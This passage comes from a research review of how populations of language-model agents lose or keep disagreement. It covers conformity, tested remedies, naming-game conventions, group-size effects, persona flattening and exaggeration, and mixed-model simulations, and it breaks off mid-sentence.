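On their own, the agents lost 44% of their variance on average. Nearly all of that loss came between the first and second rounds, and the variance then stayed between 0.31 and 0.33. Part of the early drop may come from the instructions, since only the first-round prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned stance. The groups lost 70% of their variance in the small-world network, 82% in the block network and 86% in the fully connected one. The groups ended less diverse than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 comparisons.

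Across the three networks, the groups' average variance fell by 0.46, from 0.573 to 0.113. It fell by 0.25 in the solo runs, which had no discussion, leaving 0.21, or about 46% of the total loss, for the conversation. In the fully connected network, conversation caused about 60% of the loss among Llama agents and 37% among Qwen agents.

In 53 of the 108 discussions, every agent that still held a stance ended on the same side. In 21 of those, all 25 agents held exactly the same stance, always the strongest one available (+1 or −1). Another 36 discussions ended with a minority of six agents or fewer, and only two ended with two firm camps of at least seven agents each. Averaging cannot explain this convergence, because the groups started evenly divided and averaging would have brought them close to 0.

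The agents' average distance from neutral was 0.70 in the first round, then rose to 0.78 in the groups and fell to 0.60 in the solo runs. The model that scored the answers tends to exaggerate their strength, but it scored both sets of answers, so this error is unlikely to explain why the two averages moved in opposite directions. The researchers also repeated the main comparison using the agents' self-declared stances. The groups were again less diverse than the solo agents in 98 of 108 cases, although the average gap shrank from 0.21 to 0.19.

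Single discussions were much less predictable than the averages. For each combination of model, question and network, the researchers ran three discussions with different starting populations, and all three ended in the same kind of final state in only 8 of 36 combinations. The shape of the network made little reliable difference. Fully connected groups ended less diverse than small-world groups, but the difference was no longer clear in the declared stances. The comparison also mixes the network's shape with how much each agent reads, because agents in the small-world network read about six answers per round instead of 24.

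All three models are small, but Fadel and colleagues warn that larger ones may not behave more independently, because earlier research found that more accurate models make more of the same errors as one another.

### Answers that change without any discussion

The size of a solo effect depends on the model and on how researchers ask the question. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of control to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions separately and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each agent then answered the disputed questions again in three parallel versions, one where it reconsidered alone, one where it saw the other agents' answers, and one where it saw both their answers and their reasoning.

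Agents changed 47% of their answers after seeing the others' answers, but they also changed 37% when they reconsidered alone. Of the answers they kept when they reconsidered alone, the agents switched 29% to another agent's answer once they saw it, and a further 15% only after they also read the reasoning.

Adopting other agents' answers brought no clear benefit. Agents adopted an answer without reading any reasoning in 960 cases. They corrected a mistake in 349 of these, replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 295, and swapped one wrong answer for another in 316. Majority votes on all 4,900 questions were right 77.35% of the time, whether agents had fully exchanged their reasoning or reconsidered alone, although the exchange used 57% more text.

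The solo rate varied from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same test. The prompt's wording also mattered. On another set of questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. A solo run is therefore a fair comparison only if its prompt matches the group's. The 25-agent discussions meet this condition, because the solo prompt differs only in leaving out the neighbours' answers.

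### Three attempts to slow the collapse

Fadel and colleagues also tested three remedies, each in all 108 discussions. The remedies changed what the agents read, the instructions in their prompt, or which of their answers were counted, but not the underlying model.

*Private Anchor* separates what an agent thinks from what it says in public. The agent writes a private reply that nobody else sees, and then a public one. The program keeps a self-trust value α, between 0.75 and 0.95, and uses it to compute an anchor:

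anchor = α × (agent's private stance) + (1 − α) × (neighbours' average public stance)

For example, if α is 0.85, an agent at −0.67 whose neighbours average +0.33 has an anchor of −0.52. A judge model compares the agent's next private answer with the anchor and checks whether the agent gives a reason for any difference. If the agent has simply followed the group, the program leaves that shift out of the anchor. When at least a quarter of an agent's neighbours, and at least two of them, have moved in the same direction without giving a reason, the program raises α to its maximum. The public prompt shows the agent its α as a percentage and tells it to rely on its own view.

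*Order-Balanced Memory-Reinforced Debate* (OBMRD) changes how arguments reach an agent. The program removes names from the arguments, merges near-identical ones, groups the rest by side and adds a note that the number of arguments is not a reason to change one's mind. If a side has shrunk to 30% or less, both among the agent's neighbours and in the whole group, the program again shows the agent that side's arguments from the last two rounds. The agent then answers twice, once with the arguments in favour listed first and once with those against first. Its stance changes only if both answers move in the same direction, and then only by the smaller of the two moves. For example, if an agent at +0.33 moves to 0 under one order and to −0.67 under the other, the program records 0. If an agent with a definite stance has not moved for two rounds, another copy of the model writes an argument for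 the opposite side, which the agent must answer.

*Role-Grounding Reasoning* is the simplest. Before giving its view, each agent writes one sentence about something specific to its role, such as a nurse's experience of patients in a heatwave, and must reason from it. Under the prompt, agreement with others does not count as a reason.

| Remedy | Discussions with more variance than without it | Average variance, round 10 | Average round at which variance had halved | Discussions where it never halved |
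|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.113 | 2.84 | 3 |
| Private Anchor, public replies | 65 of 108 | 0.179 | 3.88 | 19 |
| Private Anchor, private replies | 68 of 108 | 0.169 | 2.85 | 4 |
| OBMRD | 84 of 108 | 0.226 | 3.95 | 17 |
| Role-Grounding Reasoning | 74 of 108 | 0.187 | 3.64 | 24 |

All the remedies except private replies delayed the halving of the variance by about one round; private replies did not delay it. Without a remedy, 62% to 69% of the groups' total loss had occurred by the second round. The remedies probably weaken the group's influence in each round without removing it, so a long enough discussion still loses most of its diversity.

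The halving measure is a hard test, however, because solo agents keep only about 57% of their starting variance. A remedy that cancelled the whole effect of conversation would leave a typical group just above the threshold. Measured against the solo level of 0.324, OBMRD recovered about half of the diversity lost to conversation, and the other remedies recovered between a quarter and a third. OBMRD also made groups less extreme in 91 of the 108 discussions, and none of its groups ended in complete consensus.

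Some of the apparent gains are due to chance. If a discussion happens to collapse completely, almost any repeat of it will look better, with or without a remedy. The gains were largest where the original discussion had collapsed, and mostly negative in the ten discussions that had lost nothing beyond the solo level. To check for this effect, Fadel and colleagues sorted discussions by how the other two starting populations had ended. OBMRD and the private replies still helped more in cases prone to collapse, but the public replies and Role-Grounding Reasoning no longer did.

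Another reason for caution about the two more elaborate remedies is that the model that scores stances also acts as judge or gatekeeper within them, so it helps produce the results it measures. The researchers chose OBMRD's 30% threshold by looking at the same runs. Since they did not measure the quality of the arguments, they cannot say whether OBMRD keeps a real debate going or only makes agents slower to respond.

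Role-Grounding Reasoning made the agents sound much more distinct. A simple classifier could identify an agent's job from its final answer 74% of the time, compared with 18% in ordinary discussions and 16% by chance. But the discussions with the most recognisable roles did not reliably keep the most variance in opinion, so agents can sound different and still agree.

### Following the majority

The solo runs show that reading other agents causes the extra loss, but not how. One explanation is that agents copy whatever most others say. Giordano De Marzo, Claudio Castellano and David Garcia tested this in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024), using choices with no content. Each agent held one of two random letters, saw a list of all the other agents with their letters, and then chose a letter again. The prompt did not tell it to agree. Dolan (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence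 agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* that after an average of ten updates per agent, all groups of 50 running on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus had reached full agreement, while no group on GPT-3.5 Turbo had.

The agents' choices followed a law that physicists use for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the majority of the others. In its standard form:

probability of choosing A = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

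Here m is the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B, β is the majority force, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to +1. Suppose 60% of the agents hold A, so m is 0.2. If β is 2, an agent has a 69% chance of choosing A, and the majority grows. If β is 0.5, the chance is 55%, and the majority shrinks back towards an even split. The majority grows when β is above 1 and shrinks when β is below 1. For most models, the measured force weakened as groups grew, so each model has a critical group size above which its agents no longer agree. For the strongest models tested, that size was over 1,000 agents.

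Majority-following is consistent with the one-sided endings of the 25-agent discussions. When 12 agents are on each side, the group can tip towards whichever side first gets ahead by chance. Majority-following does not explain why the agents also became more extreme, since an agent can join the majority without taking the strongest position on that side.

Majority-following can also carry a group away from its model's default opinion. In a follow-up study that Dolan describes, De Marzo and others tested nine models on 100 pairs of opposing opinions and found that each agent's choice depended on both the majority's opinion and the model's own leaning. Groups of 50 agents often held a position against their individual preferences for a long time because an early majority had formed around it. A few agents programmed never to change their opinion could flip the whole group, which stayed flipped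 after the researchers removed them.

More recent models don't all conform in this way. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (Yang, 2026) measured how far GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max move towards others. Each agent had an opinion between 0 and 100, saw a neighbour's number and gave an updated one. When the neighbour's number rose by 10 points, a DeepSeek agent's answer rose by 4.3 points and a Claude agent's by 1.5. A number that wasn't presented as anyone's opinion had almost the same effect as a neighbour's opinion, so agents with a single neighbour seem to respond to information rather than social pressure.

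Claude and GPT-5.5 agents were influenced roughly three times as strongly by the numbers when they faced five neighbours instead of one. When Yang gave the agents written opinions from a group, Claude and GPT-5.5 agents moved noticeably, but the other three models barely responded, including DeepSeek, which had been the easiest to move with a single number. In discussions among six agents, the final spread of opinions on the 100-point scale averaged 3.0 for Claude and 4.6 for GPT-5.5, but between 59 and 76 for the others. A model's response to one other agent is therefore a poor guide to how a group of its agents will behave.

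Yang's results also differ from the 25-agent discussions in where groups end up. On debatable questions such as remote work and nuclear power, the agents' final average stayed within about 1.5 points of the initial one for all four models tested, as it would under plain averaging. Yang's agents exchanged numbers and ran on much larger models, while those in the 25-agent study exchanged short arguments. Either difference could explain why Yang's groups compromised, and no experiment has varied them separately.

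### Which arguments agents accept

Agents may also be more open to arguments on one side than on the other. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) had 140 agents running on Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B debate the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same after every plank has been replaced. They chose it because it has no scientific answer towards which a model could drift. Agents argued in pairs, and the listener accepted, rejected or ignored the argument under the same one-step rule as in the later simulation by Cau, Failla and Rossetti. In the main experiment, 20 agents started at each of the seven points on the scale.

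The agents mostly converged on agreeing with whatever statement the researchers gave them. Mistral agents came to agree that the ship was the same when given that statement, and that it was different when the researchers reversed the wording. Llama agents also came to agree with the "same" statement, but ended up mildly disagreeing with the "different" one.

The researchers first attributed this to sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with whoever it is talking to. The published article, *Selective agreement, not sycophancy* (2025), rejects that explanation because whether agents accepted an argument depended on the opinion of the agent making it. A sycophantic agent would accept any argument, but according to the revised manuscript by Cau, Pansanella and colleagues, Mistral agents accepted more than 60% of arguments from agents who agreed with the statement more than they did, and as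 few as 20% from agents who agreed less. Llama agents showed the same tendency more weakly.

A small example shows how this shifts a whole population. Suppose one agent is at 2 and another at 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, and either is equally likely to be the listener. When listening, the lower agent moves up one step 60% of the time, and the upper agent moves down one step 20% of the time. Acceptances alone therefore raise the pair's total by an average of 0.2 steps per meeting. Rejections add to this rise, because agents mostly reject the less agreeable view and then step further away from it. In the pairwise compromise of Deffuant and Weisbuch, by contrast, the total would stay the same.

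The researchers also simulated agents that always accepted the other's opinion, and most ended at "strongly disagree". This simulation is weaker evidence against sycophancy than the acceptance rates are. A rule that treats both directions alike should not favour either end of the scale when opinions start out balanced, so the result probably reflects some detail of how they built the simulation.

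It is less clear that the agents were responding to the arguments. Brockers and colleagues measured an agreement bias in some models. A listener with this bias would accept arguments for the statement and reject arguments against it, whatever their quality. Distinguishing the bias from persuasion would require a version of the experiment in which the listener gives its view again without hearing an argument, as in the solo runs.

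About a fifth of the arguments contained a logical fallacy, such as an irrelevant point or an appeal to authority. In the main experiment, listeners still changed their opinion after 54% to 71% of these arguments, depending on the model and the wording.

### Conventions that no single agent prefers

Debates about policy or philosophy are affected by a model's existing opinions. To study the effect of interaction alone, some researchers use the naming game, in which agents only have to agree on a word. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran it with 24 agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of three 70-billion-parameter Llama models. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five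 encounters but didn't mention that the agent belonged to a larger population.

The whole population nevertheless agreed on one letter, by round 15 for every model except Llama 2. Some agreement is unsurprising because the game rewards matching. More interestingly, certain letters became the shared choice much more often than others, even with models whose agents had shown no preference among the ten letters in their first choice.

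The researchers traced this with Llama 3.1 agents that chose between only two letters, Q and M. In its first encounter, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. After a match it almost always kept its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched to the other agent's. Choices were still balanced in the second encounter, but by the third, agents chose M 56.3% of the time.

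The imbalance came from how agents responded to mixed histories. An agent that had played M when its partner played Q, then Q when its partner played M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With M and Q swapped in the history, agents chose Q only 45.1% of the time. An unbiased agent would choose Q in the second case as often as M in the first. Once M has a slight lead, agents meet it and match on it more often, which strengthens the lead until everyone uses M.

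This preference becomes visible only after agents have gained experience of one another, so testing a single agent with an empty memory would not reveal it.

The same bias made some conventions much easier to overturn than others. After a population had settled on one letter, the researchers added committed agents that always used the other one. The share of committed agents needed to make the rest switch ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. With Llama 3.1, a population that started out agreeing on Q switched to M without any committed agents.

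### How group size changes the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) asked how far results from one group size carry over to another. They used two-word games with eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman", on QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Running a language model for thousands of agents would have been too expensive, so they recorded the probability that each model gives to each word in each possible memory state, and simulated the agents by drawing from these tables. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. In checks, the simulated agents closely matched agents that ran on the real models.

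In groups of 24, interaction changed individual preferences in three ways. It strengthened some, such as a preference for "Mexican" over "American". It created others where single agents had been neutral, such as a preference for "African" over "White". It also reversed some, so that Llama agents that individually preferred "straight" settled on "gay" as a group. The classical naming game with biased agents predicts only the strengthening. Single agents on QwQ, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups on QwQ and Phi-4 settled on "her" and groups on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his".

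Larger groups made the outcome more certain. The table shows how often GPT-4o groups that reached a consensus chose "African" over "White".

| Number of agents | Consensus on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few early chance matches can spread to everyone before the agents' bias has much effect. In a large group, such accidents cancel out, and the bias determines the result. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, for Llama with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for QwQ with "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so an experiment with pairs would have found the opposite preference.

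For very large groups, the researchers replaced the simulation with an equation for the share of agents, xₖ, in each memory state k:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent in state i moves to state k after meeting an agent in state j. The first term counts agents that leave state k, and the double sum counts those that enter it. The shares stop changing once all agents agree on either word, but this consensus may be unstable, so a small disturbance can break it. For most combinations of model and words, either only the favoured word gives a stable consensus, or both words do and the population reaches the favoured one from its usual starting point. But for Llama with "less" and "more", neither consensus was stable, so large groups kept using both words indefinitely.

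These results seem to contradict De Marzo's finding that very large groups fail to agree, but the difference comes from what the agents know. De Marzo's agents saw the letter of every other agent, and the majority force weakened as that list grew. The agents in the naming game remember only five encounters, each with one partner, however large the population is.

These results apply to debates only to a limited extent, because an opinion is more than a choice between two words. In *Biases in Opinion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Cisneros-Velarde, 2025), agents decided how much funding a project should get. They mostly reached consensus when they had to pick from a list of options, but kept more diversity when they could form their opinions freely. Flint and colleagues also tested a version in which agents exchanged short justifications, and a group's bias still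 grew with its size. They didn't test whether this version also produces reversals.

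## What personas and assigned identities do to disagreement

Researchers usually try to create different views in a simulated society by giving its agents different personas. Personas do change what agents write, but they also introduce two distortions. The first is flattening, in which agents with the same group identity sound more alike than real people in that group do. The second is exaggeration, in which agents amplify the most conspicuous traits in their personas, so that groups differ more than they do in reality.

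A population of agents can be as diverse overall as a human one yet have no disagreement within groups, because the variance of its opinions is the sum of the variance between group averages and the variance within groups. Suppose four left-wing people hold opinions of −1, −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and four right-wing people hold −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. The total variance is 0.375, of which about 0.31 lies within the parties and 0.06 between them. If agents replace these people, and all the left-wing agents answer −0.6 and all the right-wing ones +0.6, the total variance is almost the same, at 0.36, but all of it lies between the parties, and no agent disagrees with its own side.

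Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured both parts on real survey answers. They built one agent from the attributes of each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and asked it 15 attitude questions that the respondent had answered. They tested how well those attributes predict the people's answers and the agents' answers. The table sets the variance of the people's answers to 1.

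| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance that the persona explains | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Variance among respondents with the same persona | 0.81 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The first row is the researchers' measurement. The other two follow approximately from the share of each model's variance that the persona explained (70% for Gemini and 73% for GPT-5-mini). People who share the traits in a persona still disagree a great deal, while agents given the same persona mostly agree. Some of the human disagreement is noise, since people don't always give the same answer twice, but the gap remained even when the researchers assumed that half of the variance in people's answers was noise. Running the agents repeatedly restores little of the missing disagreement, because the variance between runs was only 12% of the human variance that the persona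 leaves unexplained.

The agents also relied on few cues. Personal values, such as how much someone cares about tradition, accounted for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about 70% of GPT-5-mini's, compared with a third of people's. When the researchers withheld the most influential attribute, the next most influential one took its place on 13 of 15 questions. Two personas that differ in age, job and region can therefore produce the same opinion if they share the attribute most closely related to the question. This may be why the agents in Fadel and colleagues' discussions could sound like a nurse or a factory worker and still agree.

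### Groups as outsiders describe them

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared agents with 3,200 people from 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. Participants wrote answers to questions about topics such as immigration and what it is like to be a woman in America. Some answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers collected 100 answers per question and group from each of four models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored 7B.

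All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. Safety training cannot be the whole cause, because Wizard Vicuna's answers also lacked variety even though its developers had removed moralising examples from its training. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to the basic training objective, which rewards a model for producing the most likely text.

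They also found what they call misportrayal, in which an agent resembles an outsider's imitation of a group more than the group itself. On the question about life in America, this happened with agents playing a White person in 23 of 24 comparisons (six measures on four models), a person with impaired vision in 18, and a non-binary person in 16. One model playing a person with impaired vision began its opinion on immigration with "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances". Misportrayal probably occurs because online text rarely states who wrote it, and when it names a group, the writer is often an outsider. The effect did not appear when agents judged whether a message was offensive or rewrote one more positively, tasks in which identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

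Two remedies helped a little. Names common in a group, such as Darnell Pierre, often brought agents' answers closer to the group's own than the label "Black man" did. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks words, added variety, but GPT-4 became incoherent at 1.4 and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

### Partisans who overplay the part

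Exaggeration is easier to see in politics. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) modelled agents on 1,186 X users who had posted about the 2024 US presidential election. Each agent replied to the same post its user had replied to. In the minimal version, the agent was given only the user's political leaning, as a number between −1 (Democratic) and +1 (Republican). In the richer version, it was given the user's username, biography and 30 past posts instead.

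The richer version made the agents imitate partisans more faithfully but other users less so. DeepSeek-V3 agents playing Republicans wrote a Republican-leaning reply about 45% of the time with only the number and 95% of the time with the posts. For users without a clear leaning, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. The next table shows the percentage of each model's replies, across all users, that a classifier rated as neutral.

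| Model | Leaning only | Biography and past posts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 | 38% | 18% |
| Mistral 123B | 57% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V2 7B | 44% | 13% |

The middle ground shrank in all six models except Gemini 2.0 Flash, which, with the richer version, also came closest to the real users' political output.

The replies were also caricatures in style. About half of Mistral 123B's partisan Democratic replies contained an emoji, and about half a hashtag, compared with 13% and 4% for people. DeepSeek-V3 used the rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as people did, and hashtags such as #MAGA up to 10 to 15 times as often. Agents that knew only a user's leaning wrote few toxic replies, compared with about 5% for people. When the prompt included past posts, agents wrote more toxic replies, and Google's two models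 exceeded the human rate. Nearly all the models tended to write replies more toxic than the typical post they had been shown. The models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones.

These agents wrote single replies and never talked to each other, so the exaggeration came from the persona alone. It was probably greater than it would be in an ordinary simulation, because the researchers drew all the past posts from a collection about the election. They acknowledge that a sample of everything a user had posted might have produced calmer agents.

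Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, traced the exaggeration to individual sentences in the persona and then studied it in a simulated society. They used the platform from *Can We Fix Social Media?* with 500 agents, most often running on GPT-4o-mini, and personas from the 2020 American National Election Studies. A full persona lists people and organisations the agent loves or hates, then states its party and its 2020 vote. The researchers removed these three kinds of statement one after another, but kept the agents' general ideology (for example, "slightly liberal"), main political concerns and demographics.

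Before interacting, the agents rated both parties from 0 to 100. With full personas, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the other was 15 points wider than in the survey answers the personas came from. Removing the lists of loves and hates from the personas eliminated that difference. But all Democratic agents still described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican agents described Democrats the same way. This stopped only when the researchers also removed the statement of party.

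On the platform, agents with full personas formed almost no ties across party lines. Removing political statements brought the share of such ties towards the 21.5% that another team had measured among US legislators on Twitter. The change came from the private persona that instructs each agent, since removing the statements only from the public profiles that other agents see had little effect. Part of the segregation in *Can We Fix Social Media?* is therefore probably due to how the personas were written.

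Michailidis and colleagues suspect that the problem arises because surveys make respondents take a position on every question, even those they rarely think about, and a persona turns each position into a standing instruction. A party label then works much like the confirmation-bias instruction that kept Chuang and colleagues' agents divided. Adding a non-political preference, with half of the agents loving soccer and half hating it, left them just as divided by party. No version of the persona matched all the data on people. Without the lists of loves and hates, the agents rated the parties realistically but still followed almost nobody from the other side. The results were similar on GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2.

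### Whether more detail about each person helps

One reply to these findings is that the personas had too little detail. A sentence or two about someone's group invites stereotypes, so an agent given a real person's history should behave more like that person. The best evidence for this comes from Joon Sung Park and others, who built agents of more than 1,000 people from two-hour interviews. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, report that these agents scored 85% on the General Social Survey, where 100% means predicting people's answers as well as their own earlier answers do. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), agents built from both interviews and surveys scored 86% in one comparison, against 74% for agents given only demographics.

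Peng and colleagues ran a harder test of the idea. They gave each agent one person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, economic preferences and other topics. The same people then took part in 19 new studies, and the agents answered the questions from those studies too. The table compares these agents with simpler ones over 164 outcomes. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between the agent's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale. The correlation measures how well the agents predict which people score higher than others.

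| What the agent knows | Accuracy | Correlation with the person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing (model's own answers) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The extra detail improved the correlation but did not make the agents significantly more accurate than demographics alone did. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites the same project's finding that, even with this detail, the agents' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

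The two projects' headline numbers conflict less than they seem to, because Park's team calculated correlations across the questions one person answered, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for one question. If nearly everyone says littering is wrong and dislikes long queues, an agent that gives the typical answer to each question will correlate well with any individual across questions without capturing how two individuals differ. A society of agents needs accuracy across people, because disagreement consists of differences between them. Park's interviews may also contain more useful information than a questionnaire does, but the data are not public, so other researchers cannot easily check how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

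Other tests with real histories also give mixed results. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built agents from panel members' earlier answers to a long-running survey. The histories brought the overall distribution of answers closer to the human one, particularly on stable traits and values, but the agents still predicted individuals poorly and did worst where people's views were varied or rare. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, a fuller persona gave the best raw results with GPT-5.4 and the worst with Qwen3.8. Richer personas can therefore make a simulated population more realistic on average, but the unusual opinions that would sustain a disagreement are the hardest to recover. None of these studies had the improved agents talk to one another, so we don't know whether they would keep their differences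 in a discussion.

### Changing the mix of personalities

Personas can affect disagreement even when they are not political. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) varied the personalities of agents in simulated societies and measured opinions and group performance in the same 991 runs. Each persona described the agent's level on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). Most societies had 100 agents, which posted, replied and followed one another for 30 rounds and privately reported their opinions on a scale from −3 to +3. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B.

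The table shows averages for societies that discussed gun control and immigration. "Extremity" is the average distance from neutral, and the E-I index counts ties between agents on opposite sides of a question as external.

| Society | Opinion variance | Extremity | Replies to the opposing side | E-I index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.26 | 1.30 | 17% | −0.36 |
| Very similar personalities | 0.49 | 1.18 | 4% | −0.67 |
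| Very varied personalities | 1.58 | 1.39 | 18% | −0.31 |
| High agreeableness | 0.80 | 1.51 | 5% | −0.51 |
| High neuroticism | 1.53 | 1.53 | 18% | −0.47 |
| Based on published human averages | 0.48 | 1.63 | 3% | −0.83 |

Societies of agents with similar personalities lost most of their diversity and became more segregated. Some segregation happens automatically when one side shrinks, but Bin Tareaf found that personality still affected it after controlling for the fall in variance. Agreeable societies moved together towards a stronger position, while neurotic ones often split into two camps. The society modelled on human averages was the most closed. Those averages came from a self-selected online sample, so it is a poor guide to how a real population would behave.

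The effect of one personality trait can also depend on the others. Raising openness increased the variance of opinions from 0.53 to 1.38 in disagreeable societies but reduced it from 0.97 to 0.44 in agreeable ones. The reversal appeared in three of the four models where the personality instructions clearly had an effect.

Bin Tareaf had expected a trade-off in which less polarised societies would also make worse group judgements. To test this, the agents privately estimated real quantities from World Bank data. The error of a group's average estimate obeys an exact identity:

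squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

If the truth is 10 and two agents guess 8 and 14, their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The variance of the guesses is 9, so the squared error of their average (11) is 10 − 9 = 1. Averaging varied guesses therefore reduces error even if the agents learn nothing from each other.

In Bin Tareaf's simulations, societies whose agents replied more often to the opposing side made more accurate estimates. The correlation was 0.41, and it fell to 0.24 after Bin Tareaf controlled for individual accuracy and for variety in estimates and personalities. Discussion probably did not cause the higher accuracy, because the agents hardly changed their private estimates. In a second task, agents had to choose the better of two candidates by pooling facts that only some of them knew, and only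 about 12% chose correctly. The personality types that talk across divides may just be better at estimating.

Varied personalities were linked to varied opinions on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B but not on Qwen2.5-7B, where the society with varied personalities ended with less diverse opinions than the baseline. Raising or lowering a single trait had effects in the same direction on different models about as often as chance would predict. All the models were small, and the personality check was weak because an agent can answer a personality questionnaire correctly by reading its own persona.

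### Mixing different models

If personas leave agents too similar because one model writes for all of them, an obvious remedy is to use several models. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) tested the separate effects of the model and the persona. They ran 214 simulations of a social network where agents posted and commented, dividing the agents in each simulation among two, three or four open models of 20 to 32 billion parameters. They rotated the assignments so that the same persona ran on different models. The table shows how much of the variation in comments per post the model and the persona each explained.

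| Models in the mix | Agents | Explained by model | Explained by persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 30 | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Much of the model effect came from two models. Agents running on gpt-oss-20b received about 1.4 times their fair share of comments, while agents running on Magistral-Small received less than their share. The four-model runs always included both models, but the smaller mixes often left one out, so the steep rise in the last row probably reflects which models were used as well as how many.

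The agents' writing also reflected the model more than the persona. A simple classifier identified which of five models had written a text 92% of the time, and which of 43 personas the agent was playing 33% of the time. Chance would give 20% and about 2%, so the personas were also detectable, but less strongly. Roytburg and Ippolito measured attention and style rather than opinions. Their results show that agents in a mixed population do differ, but mostly by model, and that these differences could easily be mistaken for differences between the simulated people.

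Such differences may not survive a long conversation. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let groups of three agents talk without a set topic for up to 1,000 rounds, using models including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents' vocabulary kept growing, but the range of meanings soon stopped widening and was narrower than in Reddit discussions matched for topic and length. Kong and colleagues then tried 13 remedies, including mixed models, more agents, higher temperatures and training that rewarded diversity. None reliably widened the range of meanings while keeping the conversation coherent. The diversity training made separate runs differ more only because the model repeated different nonsense in each.

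A single model talking to itself showed the same slowdown, so the slowdown doesn't require interaction between agents. However, the models' conversations drifted in partly different directions, and a classifier could still identify which model had written what. With only three runs per condition, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from mixing.

These conversations had no question to debate, so they don't show how mixing models affects disagreement. The default opinions that Brockers and colleagues measured suggest that the effect depends on the topic. A population split between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B might stay divided over the dangers of artificial intelligence, where the two models' defaults differ, but would probably converge on the shape of the earth, where they agree. Even if a division lasted, it could be between Llama agents and Qwen agents, regardless of their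 personas.

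## Fixed networks and recommendation feeds

In most of the simulations so far, the links between agents did not depend on their opinions. Researchers can also connect agents mainly to others on their own side, or add a feed that picks what each agent reads. The classical models suggest that these choices largely determine the outcome. This holds only partly for language-model agents, because some models respond strongly to opposing arguments and others hardly respond.

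In the classical models, every contact moves an agent by a fixed rule. A DeGroot group reaches consensus on almost any connected network, while two bounded-confidence camps further apart than ε never influence each other, however many links join them. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, the lasting disagreement depends on the links that cross the divide. In a common version, each agent's opinion is the plain average of its own starting opinion and its neighbours' current ones. If two equal camps start at −1 and +1, and each agent has d neighbours in the other camp, the camps settle at −z and +z, where

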